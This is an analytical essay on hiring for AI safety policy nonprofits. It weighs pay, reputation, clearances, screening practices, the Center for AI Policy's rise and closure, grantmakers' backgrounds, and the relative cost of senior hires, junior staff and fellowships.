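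A former staff director might therefore worry that old colleagues will treat their advice as the funder's. That would hurt the nonprofit too, because it hires former staff directors partly for contacts who trust them. A nonprofit's bad reputation also raises the salary it must offer. Suppose Ruiz, whose reservation wage was $230,000, would want another $30,000 a year to offset the awkwardness of working for a group linked to effective altruism. Ruiz would then need $260,000 and would turn down an offer of $256,000. The nonprofit might conclude that its pay was too low, when a different name or a wider range of donors would have worked as well as a raise.

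How many people this puts off is unknown, and it may be fewer than the nonprofits fear. More than a hundred national security professionals answered a long survey paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which openly campaigns on severe AI risk, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, signed the foreword. This suggests that the subject is respectable enough in national security circles, though answering in confidence or signing a foreword is a much smaller commitment than a full-time job. Former officials who are wary of joining an AI safety nonprofit might accept a part-time fellowship, or work on AI risk at a general think tank.

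#### Party

An AI safety nonprofit can also force its staff to take sides in party disputes. In early 2026 the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Carson and Plummer joined a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials who asked Congress to investigate that decision, according to ARI. A Republican who hopes to serve under President Trump or a like-minded successor would hesitate to sign such a letter, while a Democrat would lose little by signing.

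Joining an AI company can carry political risks too. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, Cuéllar's new employer, so a Republican who joined it would face much the same problem as one who joined ARI. The Revolving Door Project's tracker names some Democrats who go into the AI industry. The project says it follows them because they are likely to hold power in a future Democratic administration, and the publicity could count against them when that administration is choosing staff. A nonprofit job might then look safer. ARI's view was also popular with the public. According to the title of its poll report, three quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

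#### Going back into government

Political appointees often leave office hoping to return, which affects where they work in the meantime. Conflict-of-interest rules favour nonprofits. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which looks at how the government could bring in experts during an AI crisis, stock options and similar holdings can create conflicts for people entering government. Selling them is unattractive for a short appointment. After three years at Anthropic, someone may have to give up a large part of their pay to take a government post, while someone who spent those years at GovAI has no company shares to sell.

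Security clearances, by contrast, can be a reason for former officials to avoid nonprofits. A clearance generally stays usable for only about two years after a person leaves a job that needs one, and few AI safety nonprofits do classified work. Getting a new clearance for the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A former intelligence official who spends three years at a nonprofit may therefore take longer to return to government. They would also no longer meet the clearance requirement for Anthropic's national security post. A defence contractor could have kept their clearance active.

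The effect of a public record on AI risk is harder to predict. Having called for strict limits on AI companies may lose a nominee votes in the Senate, but it may also appeal to an administration that shares those views. General think tanks avoid some of this risk because their scholars disagree with each other, so the views of a scholar and the institution don't reflect on each other. Staff at a small nonprofit with one cause can't easily distance themselves from that cause.

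### People nobody asked

All of these explanations apply only if former officials have considered the nonprofits and turned them down. Many may never have had an offer. Senior people in Washington often find their next job through someone they know, and the leaders of a group like GovAI, who have little government experience, know few of them. An open advert reaches people who already follow the field, so a former assistant secretary who isn't looking at AI policy job boards won't see it.

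The institute's survey is slight evidence that busy people will give their time when someone with the right connections asks. The institute approached 350 people through its professional networks, and 111 of them, nearly a third, answered more than 70 questions for an honorarium of $150. Sixteen of the 111 did so in an interview. Some respondents took part because they already cared about AI, and answering a survey is a much smaller commitment than changing jobs.

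In the invented pool of 5,000, 3,000 people drop out because they don't know about severe AI risk. If a series of conversations informed half of them, and the later shares stayed the same, the number of willing people would rise from 30 to about 52. The real gain would probably be smaller, since people who have avoided the subject may find it less convincing or interesting than those who sought it out.

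A nonprofit could test whether lack of contact is the problem by approaching 50 former officials with the right background, each through someone they know, and recording why people declined. At three hours a person, including preparation, this would take about 150 hours, or roughly a month of one employee's time. If most declined over pay or the length of the contract, better terms would help. If most were uneasy about the group's donors or its cause, higher pay would help much less. The conversations might also produce a hire, who could approach the next 50 with better introductions than the nonprofit had.

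## Too few candidates, or too few accepted

In economics, employers face a shortage when they cannot fill posts at the pay and terms they offer. AI safety nonprofits might face one because few senior policy professionals exist, because few of them apply, or because the nonprofits reject most of those who do. Higher pay helps mainly when too few people apply. It cannot quickly increase the number of people with fifteen years of Senate experience, and it does not help fill a post that stays empty because the employer keeps rejecting applicants.

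### How to tell the causes apart

| Why the post stays empty | Qualified applicants | Offers | What higher pay does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few such people exist | Few, even at companies that pay well | Candidates hold several at once | Moves people between employers, so the field gains few |
| Few apply at the terms offered | Few at nonprofits, more at better-paying employers | Candidates often decline | Brings more applicants and more acceptances |
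| Employers reject those who apply | Many | Employers rarely make one | Lengthens the queue and leaves the post empty |

An employer can usually tell from its own records why a post is unfilled. Suppose a think tank has had a senior post open for six months and has received 200 applications. That total explains very little. If only two applicants had ever run an office or negotiated a bill, and both declined an offer over pay, the problem was the pay. If twenty had that experience and the think tank made no offers, the cause was its own standards, which may or may not have been sensible.

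A shortage of candidates can be hard to distinguish from strict hiring criteria, because the employer decides who counts as qualified. The recent federal cuts may well have released more senior policy professionals than the nonprofits employ in total. An employer that also requires a record of work on AI risk is choosing from a far smaller group, and can truthfully report a shortage that its own requirement created.

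### What the field has published

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the broadest attempt to work out what kinds of people employers lack. In late April 2026 Zurek gathered every post and document on hiring that turned up from roughly the past three years, and also drew on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and conversations with people in various jobs. Zurek had been around AI safety for only four months, and asked more experienced people to comment on the draft. Much of the material came from a few prolific sources, chiefly grantmakers at Coefficient Giving and the training programme MATS, so the review could easily miss what a lobbying group needs.

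For policy jobs, the review reports a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators, but this finding rests on unpublished data. The fullest public account Zurek could find dates from 2023 and mostly describes a need for researchers who can develop their own agenda. Zurek says there is "close to zero" public information on what policy and governance organisations need, and is less certain about this subject than about any other in the review.

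Employers may be franker when their answers won't be published, but without seeing the private data, readers can't tell whether these employers had advertised, what they offered or whom they turned away. The review is therefore decent evidence that some employers want political operators, but it doesn't show why they are hard to get. It may also understate the need. Zurek points out that when an organisation can't replace a departing leader, a researcher sometimes takes over out of duty, so outsiders can't see that the post was ever empty.

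AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) comes closest to a count of vacancies. It counted 69 openings in total in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About 32 of them (46 per cent) had explicitly senior titles, such as director, principal, chief of staff or head of a team. About four (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title indicated this or the advert required no more than two years' experience. Most of the other titles did not indicate seniority.

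The count covers openings of every kind, so some of the 32 may be for engineers or office managers. A senior title also does not imply a long career. Only 11 adverts specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four, far short of the ten or more that mark a senior policy professional.

A count of openings on a single day also over-represents posts that are slow to fill. If an organisation recruits 12 senior and 12 junior people a year, and takes six months to fill each senior post but two to fill each junior one, then on an average day it has six senior posts open and two junior ones. Three quarters of its openings are senior, although only half of its recruits are. The 46 per cent could mean that these eight organisations mostly want senior people, or that their senior posts stay open longest. It doesn't show whether anyone qualified had applied.

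AIS Hiring Snapshot acknowledges two other gaps. It covers only organisations with public hiring systems, and employers fill many senior roles without advertising them. If a think tank finds its policy director through a board member's old colleague, the count does not include that search.

Applicants are even harder to count than vacancies, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving extended a 2026 hiring round for grantmakers to 24 May because too few people had applied. Low pay is an unlikely explanation, since Coefficient Giving is one of the better-paying philanthropic employers in the field. However, grantmaking is related to policy work but not the same, and "too few" may have meant too few good applications.

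A lobbyist in Britain had the opposite problem. In a comment on *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, an article that urges donors to fund lobbying, the lobbyist described having five or six years' experience and a strong network in the relevant government departments, but seeing only one or two suitable jobs in six to twelve months of looking. The obstacle was a lack of posts, not rejection by employers. Posts can be scarce in London while candidates are scarce in Washington, because a British lobbyist's contacts are of little use in Congress.

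### Experienced people who struggled to get in

In 2026 a small team interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, and seven people who run organisations in the field or match candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields that included government, law, policy and technology. Thirteen described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever attempted. One went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals eventually could no longer justify carrying on.

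The organisations did not seem to lack applicants. One received 670 applications for a single special projects job, and one hiring manager saw at least 20 people in each round who looked immediately qualified. Posts still stayed empty for months. Some of the career changers had met employers who were open about preferring to leave a post unfilled rather than risk hiring the wrong person.

Part of the problem was how employers judged commitment. Five of the people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended and which terms they used. A former staff director who cares a great deal about the risk could fail such a test. Three organisations also said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. In policy hiring, they might not distinguish a legislative director, who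 runs a member's work on bills, from a junior aide, who answers letters about them.

The employers may often have been right to reject applicants. One employer found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled. Recruiters also described CVs tailored so closely to the advert that the applicants couldn't discuss their experience on a call.

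The career changers are a skewed sample too. Most of them came forward after the same team published an earlier article on how hard the field is to enter, so people who had got in easily had little reason to reply. The team didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, or report how many had held senior posts in government. Much of the interview material concerns operations and management, where employers may hire differently than they do for policy roles.

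The most direct evidence about former officials comes from a public health specialist who had spent most of a 20-plus-year career in federal, state and local government. Several people had told the specialist that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. They said this in general conversation and about particular projects, but never about a particular vacancy, so their remarks don't show that anyone was turned down for a job for this reason.

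This would be a bad hiring rule. Some officials do grow used to working only within procedures and would be unhappy at a six-person nonprofit that has none. But a think tank hires a former official largely because that person knows the rules an agency must follow and how much discretion they leave. The specialist also objected that public health workers constantly make decisions with poor information and little money. Not everyone in the field shares the prejudice, since IAPS chose a former official as its policy director.

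Whether nonprofits should relax their demand for prior knowledge of AI safety depends on how quickly a former official can acquire it. In an earlier round of eight interviews, several people at AI safety organisations said that a capable senior professional can gain a working knowledge of the field in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks were enough, because few newcomers get the individual mentoring they would need and a short course gives people only a shallow understanding of the field's disagreements. One advocacy group in Washington relied heavily on the view that senior professionals can learn the field quickly.

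### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbied Congress for binding rules on the most advanced AI systems. Its model bill would have required developers to commission private audits and allowed a small new government office to block a system whose audit was inadequate. The center began in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. Most of the original team left soon after the first professionals arrived that winter. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, became executive director and did most of the hiring himself.

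Green-Lowe noticed that the people most concerned about AI risk, mainly philosophers and computer scientists, were among the least likely to know how to operate in Congress. He recruited both people worried about AI risk and people who knew Congress, and had them teach each other. Three people handled relations with Congress, and he says each had at least a decade on Capitol Hill. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to a Republican congressman and worked for the House transportation committee. Kate Forscey had been senior technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. Mark Reddish had represented an association of emergency call centres and first responders in Washington, but his published biography lists no job in Congress. The communications director had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign.

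The whole organisation cost about $1.6 million a year for ten people. About 7 per cent of that went on events, office space and administration, leaving roughly $149,000 per person for pay and health insurance. The average salary was therefore below $149,000, although the three lobbyists may have earned more than the average. GovAI's range for its Head of US Policy starts at $170,000. Green-Lowe says his staff earned well below the market rate and accepted it because they believed in the work.

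In 2024 he offered even less, and found that applicants tended to have "serious and obvious problems". This is one employer's impression of a handful of candidates, but it is a rare public account of how an AI safety nonprofit's applicants changed when its pay did. It is consistent with the Mexican experiment, in which the lower wage attracted less able people.

In 2024 each new employee took about 80 hours of searching and interviewing, while raising a year's pay for that person took about one hour. For ten people, that is 800 hours, or five months of full-time work, and Green-Lowe was also drafting legislation and managing the team. The centre did not reach its full size until January 2025. Green-Lowe later argued that groups like his should pay headhunters, who charge about 20 per cent of a recruit's salary. On a $150,000 salary the fee is $30,000, which is a lot for a small group but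 would have saved its director two working weeks per hire.

Donors who had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call in 2024 lost interest in 2025, and the centre's funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe lists eight funders and donors who gave nothing, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some said they had more promising opportunities, some that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had told them the centre wasn't worth funding. None offered a specific criticism. In May 2025, with about $150,000 left, or five weeks' spending, he appealed to the public for donations. Soon afterwards, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the centre's closure for lack of funding.

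*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, written by a former employee, gives a less flattering account. Several people told the author that the centre's biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly. Some staff were in the wrong roles, the team lacked technical expertise, and two founding members left early amid differing views of how to pursue the mission. The author first assumed that funders opposed advocacy itself, but came to think that most would support it and set a very high standard, expecting outstanding leaders and staff with significant experience of either AI safety or Congress.

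The centre's staff experience should have counted in its favour with funders. Green-Lowe suspects that they were strongly influenced by the early departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety. A reader of his appeal suggested more simply that when every large funder declines, there is usually a reason, which funders rarely publish. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. However, one of the same funders did support a rival that hired former officials. Open Philanthropy gave Americans for Responsible Innovation $3 million in August 2024, according to *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*. The refusals of 2025 therefore look more like a judgement on one organisation than a rejection of senior policy professionals in general.

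The centre's output doesn't resolve the argument either. It held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. The former employee says nobody really knows what impact the centre had.

The case is more useful as evidence about scarcity. In little more than a year, an obscure new group persuaded three Washington veterans to work on AI risk for less than they could have earned elsewhere. It did this by dropping the requirement that they already know the subject. The group then needed time to train them, and dropping the requirement may have contributed to the poor fit between people and roles. It is unclear from the post-mortem whether the misplaced employees were the political veterans or the AI specialists.

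The post-mortem also says that most AI safety advocates already have ten or more years' experience. It says newcomers struggle to enter the field because employers and funders want advocates with a track record, and there are few places to build one. If that is right, think tanks and funders lack senior people more than lobbying groups do.

### Political experience among grantmakers

After the closure, the centre's former director argued that funders undervalue advocacy because few of their staff have done it. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and published biographies of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he says provide the vast majority of AI safety money. He defined a political expert as someone with several years of full-time work in politics or government that included persuading others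 to adopt a position. He did not count research on AI governance, even at a Washington think tank.

He found one clear political expert. He counted five close calls as half an expert each, and ten people with about a year of internships or side projects as 15 per cent of an expert each, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5. He then counted 15 people with research backgrounds, plus the five close calls and three of the ten at half each. That makes 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 researchers, or nearly four for every political expert.

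The weights are arbitrary, but they don't decide the result. Treating all five close calls as full experts gives 7.5 experts to 16.5 researchers, or 2.2 researchers per expert. Treating them all as researchers gives 2.5 to 21.5, or 8.6 researchers per expert. The ratio also depends on whom he included. He counted recent graduates as researchers and vacant posts at Longview as close calls. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers, whose experience outsiders can't check.

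He also had an obvious interest in the answer. Four of the five funders had just refused to support his organisation, and the fifth had backed it in the past. He took some care to be fair, leaving out names and sending all five a draft a week before publication, and several corrected mistakes. He is probably right that few grantmakers in mid-2025 had worked in politics. A headcount is weaker evidence for his explanation, that researchers prefer to fund researchers. Funders who know little about politics might still have a good reason for caution, such as the fear that clumsy lobbying would turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

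The count covers only the people funders had hired, so it can't show how many former officials had applied or how many the funders had rejected. Funders were also beginning to look for such people. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, Longview advertised for a policy expert that June, and by October Coefficient Giving was seeking a senior policy advisor with at least ten years' experience.

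The grantmaker who spoke to Zurek defended the habit of hiring young people. In the grantmaker's view, foundations usually have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced one from outside the field, and outsiders have not always worked out. Moving a senior person from another AI safety job means losing the work they were doing there. The grantmaker concluded that it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn, since commitment and initiative do not depend on experience.

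Even if commitment has nothing to do with experience, that alone doesn't justify preferring younger candidates. A 45-year-old former official would be as likely to have it as a 24-year-old graduate, and an employer who could recognise it in both would take the official. The argument must also assume either that experienced applicants care less on average or that their commitment is harder to see. The second is quite plausible. A recent graduate can point to a fellowship and a year of blog posts about AI risk, whereas a staff director who has worried about it privately may have spent that year on a highways bill. If so, better ways of judging commitment would help more than a preference for youth.

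The grantmaker also argues that advocacy teaches people little about what works. This is true of the final goal, since lobbyists can't find out whether a law prevented a catastrophe. But they can learn within an hour whether a proposal interests congressional staff. According to Green-Lowe, staff responded to talk of a pause on superintelligence with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, while the idea of mandatory audits brought invitations to come back and meet more senior people. A grantmaker with ten years of such meetings would probably be better at guessing which proposals a committee will hear out, though not which would make AI safer.

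### Why senior policy posts stay empty

Washington has enough people with senior policy experience. Many left government in the federal cuts, and a little-known group hired three experienced policy staff on modest pay. The pool is small only for employers that also require a record of work on AI risk, and that requirement is partly a choice.

Rejection by employers probably explains many of the long vacancies in operations and management, where both applicants and hiring managers describe searches that draw many candidates but end without an offer. The evidence is weaker for policy posts. The screening questions, the remarks about rigid officials and the grantmaker's preference for youth show attitudes that would work against a former staff director, but there is no published case of a nonprofit turning one down. Such cases may have gone unreported, since neither side has much reason to publicise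 them.

The most likely main cause of the shortage in senior policy posts is therefore too few applicants. Many former officials don't follow the field's job boards, and others have gone to AI companies or back to their old professions. Green-Lowe's experiment with lower salaries suggests that pay matters too, at least towards the bottom of the market, and short grants presumably deter some other candidates. The evidence is indirect, and candid hiring records from a few think tanks could overturn this conclusion.

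Employers' standards also reduce the number of applicants. A former assistant secretary who reads an advert asking for deep familiarity with AI safety may reasonably conclude that the job isn't meant for them and not apply. The employer then gets few applicants and concludes that qualified people are rare. Raising the salary would do little to correct this, but the employer could rewrite the advert at almost no cost.

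To find out how much its own screening matters, a nonprofit could ask someone who has run a congressional office to read the applications it rejected for its last senior policy post, without telling them the decisions, and mark the people worth an interview. Reading 200 applications at three minutes each would take ten hours. If the reader marks nobody, the nonprofit needs to reach more people or offer better terms, but a dozen marks would mean it has been rejecting the kind of candidates it says it can't find.

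## One senior hire or several junior staff

Suppose a nonprofit finds a former staff director who will accept $320,000, the midpoint of Anthropic's range for its national security post. The same money would pay for several graduates, who are much easier to find. The opportunity cost of the senior hire is the work those graduates would have done, so the board needs to know how many of them it could hire instead.

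### The price in juniors

The full cost of a hire is roughly salary × (1 + *r*), where the overhead rate *r* covers everything the employer pays on top of salary. With *r* at 30 per cent, a senior on $320,000 costs $416,000 and a junior on $100,000 costs $130,000, so the senior must be worth at least 3.2 juniors to justify the money. A senior on $187,500, the middle of GovAI's range, costs $243,750 and must be worth about 1.9 juniors.

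The 30 per cent rate doesn't affect the ratio between the two full costs, because the same rate applies to both salaries. GovAI spent about 67 cents on other things in 2025 for every dollar it spent on staff. At a rate of 67 per cent, the full cost rises to about $534,000 for the senior hire and $167,000 for a junior, but the senior hire still costs as much as 3.2 juniors.

Overhead cancels out of the cost ratio between a senior and a junior hire only if it is proportional to salary, and some of it isn't. A desk and a health plan cost about the same for everyone, and employers stop paying Social Security tax on salary above a cap. With a flat $30,000 of overhead per person, a senior with a $320,000 salary would cost $350,000 and a junior with a $100,000 salary would cost $130,000, a ratio of 2.7. An assistant and a travel budget for the senior would push the ratio back up, so the salary ratio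 of 3.2 is a reasonable starting point.

### Pay spillover

Pay spillover is the cost of the raises an employer must give existing staff after paying one newcomer more. GovAI's Washington team has six people. If four of them each needed a $60,000 raise to accept a colleague earning $320,000, the raises would cost $312,000 a year with overhead. Including those raises, the first senior hire would cost $728,000 a year, as much as 5.6 junior staff.

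One senior hire costs as much as (*S* + *nR*) / *J* juniors, where *S* is the senior salary, *J* the junior salary, *n* the number of colleagues who get a raise and *R* the size of each raise. With two raises of $30,000, that is 4.0 juniors. A second senior hire on the same salary needs no new raises, so two would cost $1.14 million together, or 3.8 juniors each, and five would average 3.7. The raises therefore add most to the cost per hire for a nonprofit that wants only one senior person, and less for one building a senior team.

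Four raises of $60,000 is a pessimistic guess. Staff already accept that their director earns more than they do, and many would accept the same of someone who spent fifteen years in the Senate. The nonprofit can reduce demands for raises by setting one salary for each grade, as Coefficient Giving does. If the senior grade requires ten years of responsibility in government, a researcher with four years' experience would not qualify. METR already paid a member of its policy staff about $250,000 in 2024, so hiring someone at similar pay would probably put little pressure on it to raise other salaries.

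A raise may keep a good researcher who would otherwise have left for an AI company, which saves the nonprofit the cost of finding a replacement. But raises are hard to reverse. If the senior hire leaves and the post stays empty for six months, the nonprofit still spends $156,000 on the four raises in that time.

### Searches that fail and people who leave

The fieldbuilding groups Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies in the field often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants. The figures come from the groups' own hiring and conversations with about 30 leaders, and they published them while recruiting for a programme that trains people for those other vacancies. They also count only applicants who already know the field, which rules out many former officials. Still, if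 senior policy searches are similar, some will fail. If each qualified applicant had a 40 per cent chance of accepting an offer, a search would fail 60 per cent of the time with one such applicant, 36 per cent with two and 8 per cent with five.

A failed search costs little in cash. Green-Lowe said each recruit at the Center for AI Policy took 80 hours of a manager's time, which is worth about $10,000 at GovAI's midpoint. The nonprofit loses more from leaving the job vacant for months, especially if the grant that pays for the post has a fixed end date.

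Early departures cost more. If one senior hire in five leaves after six months having produced nothing, and the nonprofit pays a headhunter 20 per cent of salary for each hire, each departure wastes $272,000, made up of $208,000 in full cost and a $64,000 fee. The nonprofit has one such departure for every four successful hires, which adds $68,000 to the cost of each success, on top of its own $64,000 fee. Spread over a two-year stay, these costs add $66,000 a year. That raises the yearly cost of a senior hire to $482,000, which equals the cost of 3.7 juniors, or 6.1 with the full pay spillover.

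Juniors leave early too, but their departures cost less. Assuming the same odds of early departure and no headhunter's fee adds about $8,000 a year to the cost of a junior, which brings the cost of a senior hire, without spillover, back to 3.5 juniors. Failed hires change that figure by less than half a junior, while spillover can change it by more than two. A board with limited time should think harder about its pay grades than about headhunters' fees.

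### How many juniors one supervisor can handle

The comparison so far leaves out the time needed to supervise junior staff, so it understates their cost. In late 2025 the training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many said that each senior researcher could mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffered, even when there was money to hire more. Employers responded by choosing people who needed little supervision. Only a few of the interviews were about governance jobs, but senior staff in any office can supervise only a limited number of people.

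If a junior needs five hours of a supervisor's time a week for 48 weeks, that comes to 240 hours a year. A supervisor paid at GovAI's midpoint costs about $127 an hour, so supervision adds roughly $30,500 and brings the junior's total cost to $160,500. At that cost, a senior on a $320,000 salary must be worth 2.6 juniors, down from 3.2 before counting supervision, and a senior on $187,500 must be worth 1.5.

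Supervision time also limits how many juniors an organization can usefully hire. A supervisor who can spare 20 hours a week has room for four juniors at five hours each. If an unsupervised junior does half as much useful work as a supervised one, a fifth junior adds only half a junior's work for a full junior's pay, whether one person goes without supervision or all five get a little less. The limit is six juniors if each needs three hours a week, and two if each needs eight.

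Programmes in the field assign few trainees to each mentor. In the winter of 2023–24 MATS had 63 trainees and 20 mentors, about three trainees per mentor, and it says it now places around 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. Most mentors have other jobs, so a full-time manager could take on more people than these ratios suggest. But in a survey of its earlier alumni, MATS found that the mentors who helped least were generally those with very little time or little mentoring experience.

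The comparison changes a great deal once the existing supervisors have no time for more staff. A think tank in that position with $936,000 a year to spend could hire 7.2 more juniors (counting a part-timer as 0.2), but they would do the work of only 3.6 because nobody would have time to supervise them. It could instead hire one senior on a $320,000 salary and four juniors, who would do the work of four and take up half of the senior's week. The second plan gets more done even if the senior does nothing useful with the other half.

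This is a good argument for hiring a supervisor, but it doesn't show that the supervisor should be a former official. GovAI has promoted researchers from within, and a supervisor on $187,500 could in principle manage four juniors just as well for $172,250 a year less. The rest of a $320,000 salary has to be justified by contacts and experience. Some of that experience is useful to juniors. The governance employers MATS interviewed complained that technically strong candidates often did not know how Congress differs from the executive branch or which agencies do what. They said much of this knowledge comes only from working in or near government, so a former official may be the only person in the office who can teach it.

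### Years for a junior to mature

A graduate who is worth a third of a senior today may be worth much more in five years. Suppose a junior does one unit of useful work in the first year and half a unit more each year after, reaching three units in the fifth year. The junior's pay starts at $100,000 and rises by $15,000 a year, and the junior needs five hours of supervision a week in the first two years only. The senior's output and pay stay the same each year.

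Over five years, the junior does ten units of work and costs about $906,000, including supervision. The senior, on a salary of $320,000, costs $2.08 million over the same period, which would buy 23 units of work from juniors. To match that output, the senior must average 4.6 units a year, or 4.6 times what a junior does in the first year. The table shows this multiple for other periods and salaries.

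| Years that count | Senior on $187,500 | Senior on $320,000 | Senior on $320,000, with spillover of $312,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 10.6 |

Assuming no spillover, a senior hire worth four juniors is therefore good value at $320,000 over three years but poor value over ten. At $187,500, the same person is good value over any of these periods.

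The ten-year row makes hiring juniors look better than it is, since few would stay that long. If one in five leaves each year and the nonprofit replaces them with new graduates, the ten-year figure for a senior on $320,000 falls from 6.0 to 4.7 and the five-year figure falls from 4.6 to about 4. The loss is smaller for the field as a whole, because some of those who leave take their training to other AI policy jobs.

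The assumption that juniors keep improving at the same rate is also optimistic for those who never leave the think tank. They will get better at research and writing, but the employers MATS interviewed stressed experience inside government and wanted fellowships to place people in congressional offices and agencies.

How many years to count depends on when the important decisions come. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), bipartisan legislation in the summer of 2026 raised the possibility of the US government shutting down dangerous AI systems. If Congress settles the main rules within two years, a junior hired now will have had little time to improve, and the second row of the table applies. If AI policy keeps producing new laws and agencies for decades, as financial regulation has, the lower rows matter more. A funder can't know which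 will happen, and might reasonably spend on both senior and junior staff.

AI makes it harder to judge what junior staff are worth. The employers MATS interviewed expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years and more for people with judgement, because experienced engineers catch mistakes in AI-written code that beginners miss. This evidence comes from programming, where it is easy to check whether something works. If the same happens with policy memos, junior staff will produce more first drafts, but the office will need someone who can tell which ones a committee would take seriously.

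### What training costs and how many stay

A funder can also spend the money for junior staff on fellowships, which are shorter and cheaper than jobs. In a November 2025 reply to *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of one more fellow at $40,800. The ten-week fellowship that MATS offered for autumn 2026 includes a stipend of about $11,500 and up to $18,400 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Policy fellows need little computing, so a similar policy fellowship might cost a little over $20,000.

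GovAI's stipend for three months in Washington was $18,000 plus travel support, according to an advert on fundsforNGOs. That excludes the organisers' pay and the cost of supervision. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* says each fellow is assigned a supervisor. About 60 per cent of alumni stay in AI governance, so GovAI spends about $30,000 on stipends alone for each one who does. Others went on to further study, temporary posts or other work, including technical AI safety.

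The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, pays much more. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the 2027 terms as $130,000 for a year and up to $23,000 for benefits, training and relocation, a total of up to $153,000 per fellow. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists last year's salary as $113,000, so fellows' pay has risen 15 per cent in a year.

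Horizon's overall spending gives a higher figure. It apparently spent about $5.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* says it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 due in 2026. If the 80 were spread evenly over four years, the cost would be about $260,000 per fellow placed. This is probably an overestimate, since some fellows stay for a second term and Horizon also spends money on recruiting and training later groups. Still, a programme's average cost per fellow is higher than the stipend.

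#### Who stays, and who would have stayed anyway

The programmes report high retention. Kidd says 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, and Horizon says over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Horizon's figure covers biotechnology and other subjects as well as AI, and a government job does not necessarily involve work on AI risk.

Alumni surveys can overstate how many people stay in a field, because those who left have less reason to answer. In 2024, 78 per cent of respondents to the MATS alumni survey were working on AI alignment or control, but only 46 per cent of alumni replied. The true share would be 36 per cent if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90 per cent if they had all stayed. More than a third of the respondents still in the field were working independently. MATS collected 123 more responses in 2025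 and warned that they came mostly from its engaged and successful alumni.

A programme's alumni also include many who would have found similar work without it. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting your foot in the door*, tried to measure how many. They used online job profiles to follow the careers of 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 intakes of four American public service fellowships, for up to nine years after they applied. Finalists reached the last stage of selection but did not take up a place, so they presumably wanted a government career about as much as the fellows did. They compared how the two groups' employment changed over time.

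In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap later shrank but remained eight years after the fellowship began. Fifty-seven per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point. Selectors may have picked the more determined finalists, which would make the fellowships look more effective than they are. None of the four programmes was about AI.

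Suppose Horizon's effect is also 30 percentage points, with 90 per cent of its fellows going into policy and 60 per cent who would have done so anyway. Then 100 places at $153,000 each bring in 30 people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, at $510,000 a person. That is more than the cost of employing a senior on $320,000 for a year, without spillover. But Horizon's fellows also do a year of work for their hosts, and some of the extra 30 will stay in policy for many years. With the same 30-point effect, a ten-week policy place costing $22,400 would bring in an extra person for about $75,000, although a shorter programme probably changes fewer careers.

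#### Hiring someone who already had a job in the field

Whether junior staff would have found a job elsewhere matters less when a nonprofit creates a new post. If GovAI hires a graduate into a new post whom IAPS also wanted, IAPS will hire the next person on its list. With about 220 applications for every place at GovAI and more than 3,700 for the policy fellowship at FAS, that person is probably almost as good. The field gains one more worker, even though the graduate would have worked on AI risk anyway.

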